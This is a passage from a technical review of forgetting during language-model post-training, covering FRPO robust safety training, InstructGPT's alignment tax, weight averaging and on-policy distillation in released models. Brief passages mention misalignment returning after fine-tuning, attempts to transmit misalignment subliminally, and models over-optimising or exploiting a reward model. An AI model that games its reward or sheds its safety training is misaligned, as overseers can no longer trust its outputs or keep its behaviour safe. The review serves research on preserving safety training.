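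In Yanagisawa and colleagues' experiments, the unwanted trait mostly remained absent after the penalty ended, whereas in Soligo and colleagues' experiments misalignment returned. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't explain how an early penalty has a lasting effect. They also tried to transmit misalignment subliminally but couldn't do so reliably, so their results don't show whether a fading penalty would protect safety training.

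### Safety training that allows for later fine-tuning

The developer of the original model can't make customers use a penalty, but can try to make the safety training harder to undo. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, modified GRPO for this purpose. Ordinary GRPO maximises the average reward of the current model π. Their version, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any later model Q could have while staying within a KL limit:

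maximise over π: the minimum over Q of the average reward under Q, subject to average KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here ρ is the KL limit, not a curvature. The worst model within the limit multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, so bad answers gain the most. A larger ρ corresponds to a smaller λ. Substituting this worst case into the objective gives, apart from a constant,

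−λ · ln( average of exp(−r/λ) under π )

Suppose model A earns a reward of 1 on three quarters of its answers and 0 on the rest, while model B always earns 0.7. Ordinary training favors A because its average reward is higher, at 0.75. With λ = 0.2, the robust objective scores A at only 0.27 and B at 0.70. Later training can easily make A's bad answers more common, but B gives no bad answers that it could amplify.

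To choose ρ, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned models in many ways and measured each one's KL divergence from the starting model. Most stayed within 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed beyond that point. Safety also declined as the KL divergence grew.

Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on Alpaca or school maths when their safety training had used FRPO rather than ordinary GRPO. The FRPO models didn't keep more refusals because they learned less, since Mistral's maths accuracy after fine-tuning was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO.

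FRPO also reduced the loss of maths ability. Two versions of a maths model, one trained with FRPO and one with GRPO, each scored 73.0% on 500 competition problems. After both were fine-tuned on code, the FRPO version scored 64.5% on the maths problems and the GRPO version scored 42.3%, while their coding scores were almost identical. The 64.5% came from the best of seven FRPO settings, and the other six scored between 44.5% and 63.1%.

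Sabbaghi and colleagues also compared FRPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters that still perform well after any change within a small L2 distance. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation to GRPO preserved safety better than GRPO alone after fine-tuning on maths, but not as well as FRPO. They argue that an L2 limit includes many parameter changes that later training would never make, while a KL limit covers the changes in output that matter. They tested only the default L2 radius, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap with FRPO.

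FRPO's guarantee holds only if later training stays within the chosen KL limit. The main tests used ordinary instructions, maths and helpfulness data, so they don't show how well the safety training would hold up if a customer deliberately trained the model on harmful answers.

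## Reports from developers of released language models

Developers train a chat model in several stages after pretraining, and each stage can damage what the model learned earlier. Their papers and technical reports describe this damage, and the remedies they chose, in models built for release.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's answers to about 13,000 prompts. Next, they had people rank several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the fine-tuned GPT-3's reward on 31,000 prompts.

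People strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of other abilities caused by training a model to do what people want. To reduce it, they mixed gradients from the pretraining data into the PPO updates, which is a form of replay. These are scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples:

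| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

In InstructGPT, mixing pretraining data into reinforcement learning removed most of the performance loss on public benchmarks and hardly changed people's preferences for the model's outputs. It helped less on DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, when the prompt had no worked examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised fine-tuned model 15.8, the reinforcement learning model 13.1, and the reinforcement learning model with pretraining data 15.2. Most of the loss was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

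The training objective also included a KL penalty, so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger one could replace the pretraining data. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the KL coefficient as high as 2.0, 100 times its default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell sharply. In the same model, a large enough weight on the pretraining data restored both scores with little loss of reward.

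A likely reason is that the penalty applied only to the model's answers to customers' prompts. Fewer than a fifth of those prompts asked for classification or question answering, so the penalty protected reading comprehension only indirectly. The choice of reference model matters less, since pulling the model towards GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

### What the KL term is for

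InstructGPT's training maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · average of ln π(z)

x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the current model π, r is the reward, and z is a pretraining text. The logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, is the reverse KL divergence from the SFT model. The coefficients β and γ set the strength of the KL penalty and the pretraining term.

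Ouyang and colleagues included the KL penalty to keep the model from over-optimising the reward model. They had trained the reward model mostly on rankings of answers written by SFT models, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. Without a penalty, PPO can train the model to produce answers that earn a high reward but that people dislike. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a second purpose, keeping the model near outputs whose language quality is known to be reasonable. Limiting forgetting is a third purpose, and the best penalty strength for one may not suit the others. People rated InstructGPT highest when the penalty coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

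Without the pretraining term, the ideal model has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose one answer earns 0.1 more reward than another. With β = 0.02, training ideally multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e⁵, or 148. With β = 2, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.05, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference.

The developers of Qwen had more success with the KL penalty. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), a coefficient of 0.04 was enough to counteract the alignment tax on common sense and reading comprehension, but not on code or maths. They therefore added a pretraining gradient, and found that giving it too much weight impeded the training on human preferences. They limit the KL finding to their own reward model, and a difference in reward models may explain why OpenAI's result on reading comprehension was different.

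### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also reduce the alignment tax after training, by averaging the weights from before and after:

averaged θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ = θ0 + αd

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared this with other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B. They first fine-tuned the model on chat conversations, then repeatedly sampled 32 answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose and then fell.

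The alternatives were early stopping, L1 and L2 penalties on the distance from θ0, LoRA, and a penalty on the squared change in output probabilities. All of them reduced both forgetting and the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others across a range of settings. In separate PPO runs, it also did much better than KL penalties of strength 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even when it used four times as much pretraining text as new data. Lin and colleagues point out that the replayed text was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have included little that was relevant to some abilities.

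The linear theory doesn't explain why averaging works so well. In the two-parameter model, averaging the plain fine-tuning result with θ0 at α = 0.5 gives a movement of (0.5, 0.5), the same as the L2 penalty. Lin and colleagues suggest that the old and new networks rely on partly different features, and that an averaged network can use both. In support of this, averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

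Lin and colleagues then chose a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a released chat model, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. A GPT-4 judge also preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's own 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. These gains are small, but averaging needs only one training run, after which developers can try many values of α. Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2. By their formula, this value keeps only a fifth of the change in the weights, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it doesn't reduce the reward, so developers should test the value first.

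*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) later found that merging pretrained and instruction-tuned weights also restored calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, while maintaining or improving accuracy. Averaging several specialist models seems harder. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, warns of a "see-saw effect" in which improving performance in one subject worsens it in another.

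### KL terms in recent reinforcement learning

Much reinforcement learning now rewards answers that a program can check, such as maths results or code that passes tests. These rewards are usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens one of the original reasons for a KL penalty. Developers differ on whether to keep the penalty.

DeepSeek kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a model for catalytic materials also kept the penalty, to prevent degraded language, shifts in answer format and outputs that exploit the reward.

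Z.ai, a Chinese company, removed the KL-divergence penalty from GLM-5's reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). The developers of Aryabhata 2, a model for science and maths problems, left it out because their two graphics cards couldn't hold both the model in training and the reference model that the penalty requires (*Aryabhata 2*, 2026). Neither reason implies that the penalty had failed to prevent forgetting.

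A model can forget skills that it gained earlier in the same reinforcement learning run. A KL penalty towards the starting model can't directly protect skills that the starting model lacked. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares this penalty, at strengths of 0.001 and 0.01, with replay of the model's own successful answers. In maths, both penalty strengths limited learning and allowed more lasting losses than replay did. In coding, the starting model could already solve nearly all the problems within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of this ability but sharply limited further improvement.

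### Repairing a model by distillation

In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reported figures on restoring a lost skill. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it further trained Qwen3-8B on them. It tested the model with questions about the documents and with IF-eval, a benchmark for following instructions.

Training on the documents alone nearly halved the IF-eval score. Thinking Machines then mixed in chat data, which consisted of Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from the public Tulu 3 collection. When chat data made up at least 30% of the mixture, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. Using LoRA didn't prevent the forgetting, and the model learned less about the documents.

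Training Qwen3-32B only on its own answers still lowered its IF-eval score. On average, training on such data should leave the model unchanged, but every finite batch differs slightly from the model's full distribution. Once a few steps have changed the model, the stored answers are no longer samples from it. Self-SFT's poor retention in Chen and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation.

On-policy distillation avoids the problem by sampling new answers throughout training. The retrained model generated answers to Tulu 3 prompts, the original Qwen3-8B assigned a probability to each token, and training reduced the reverse KL divergence between the two models. This stage used none of the internal documents.

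| Model | Questions about documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

The final model kept 23 of the 25 points gained by training on documents alone, and lost 2 points on IF-eval instead of 40. Knowledge scores rose during the repair, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better can use its knowledge better. But IF-eval was the only test of earlier skills in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether maths or coding also recovered.

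### Distillation in released models

GLM-5's developers use the same approach as their final training stage. They found that successive rounds of reinforcement learning with different goals could gradually erode earlier skills. The final checkpoints from earlier stages therefore serve as teachers, each on prompts from its own training. For every token the current model writes, the training signal is

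ln(teacher's probability) − ln(current model's probability)

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. This again minimises a reverse KL divergence. Z.ai removed the KL penalty from one stage but used a KL divergence as the whole objective of a later stage, with a different reference model for each skill.

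Other developers train specialist models separately and then combine them through distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation. KAT-Coder-V2.5 combines five specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven, and the model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve. Motif's developers omit the usual KL penalty towards a reference model during distillation.

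Learning from specialist models can itself cause forgetting. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that NVIDIA counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier checkpoint of the model as the teacher for subjects that no specialist covers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar "self-anchor", a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. This copy is the teacher for 5% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 10% in the second. On those prompts, distillation amounts to a KL penalty for moving away from the frozen copy.

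NVIDIA also found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. It therefore weighted the first stage towards subjects that improve quickly and tend to decline later, and the second towards subjects that improve more slowly. In the second stage, it replaced each teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% current model. The signal for any token then can't fall below ln 0.8, or about −0.22, even if the teacher gives the token a probability near zero.

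Independent tests show that distillation can preserve existing skills better than SFT but learn new ones less fully. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on agent tasks. With 8-billion-parameter teachers, SFT recovered 99.3% of their performance but lost 14.8 points on other tasks, while on-policy distillation recovered 73.3% and lost 3.3. With teachers of the model's own size, which is closer to restoring skills from an earlier checkpoint, both methods recovered at least 96%, and SFT lost 5.4 points while distillation lost 2.1. Averaging weights before distillation can also help. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), distillation failed to recover some teachers' skills, and starting it from merged weights improved the result.

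Developers also use replay, which mixes earlier kinds of training data into the new data, but it can fail to preserve a skill. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on 65 billion tokens, mostly software-engineering data, with 20% pretraining text and 5% long-context data mixed in. The model's score on RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, fell from 79.9 to 33.5 on inputs of one million tokens. The training sequences were only about a quarter that long, which probably explains the drop. Training on another 9 billion tokens at the full length raised the score to 81.0.

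### Gaps in the public record

Few of these reports measure the effect of a single remedy separately. The GLM-5 report gives the loss function and batch size for its final distillation stage but no scores from before and after, so readers can't tell how much skill the stage restored or whether keeping the KL penalty would have made the stage unnecessary.

Outside researchers often can't repeat the developers' work because the training data are private. OpenAI trained on its customers' prompts, Thinking Machines on its own documents, and NVIDIA trained one of its specialist vision models on internal data.

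Developers also choose which results to publish and when. In experiments with a smaller model, NVIDIA found that average scores on four benchmarks rose with the share of Indian-language data, but it left the analysis of English retention to a later report. Thinking Machines ran its experiments on Tinker, a training service it sells, so it has a commercial interest in the method's success. Most of the recent reports come from developers who release their models' weights. Companies with the strongest closed models disclose much less about their training, so outsiders mostly don't know whether those companies still use KL penalties.
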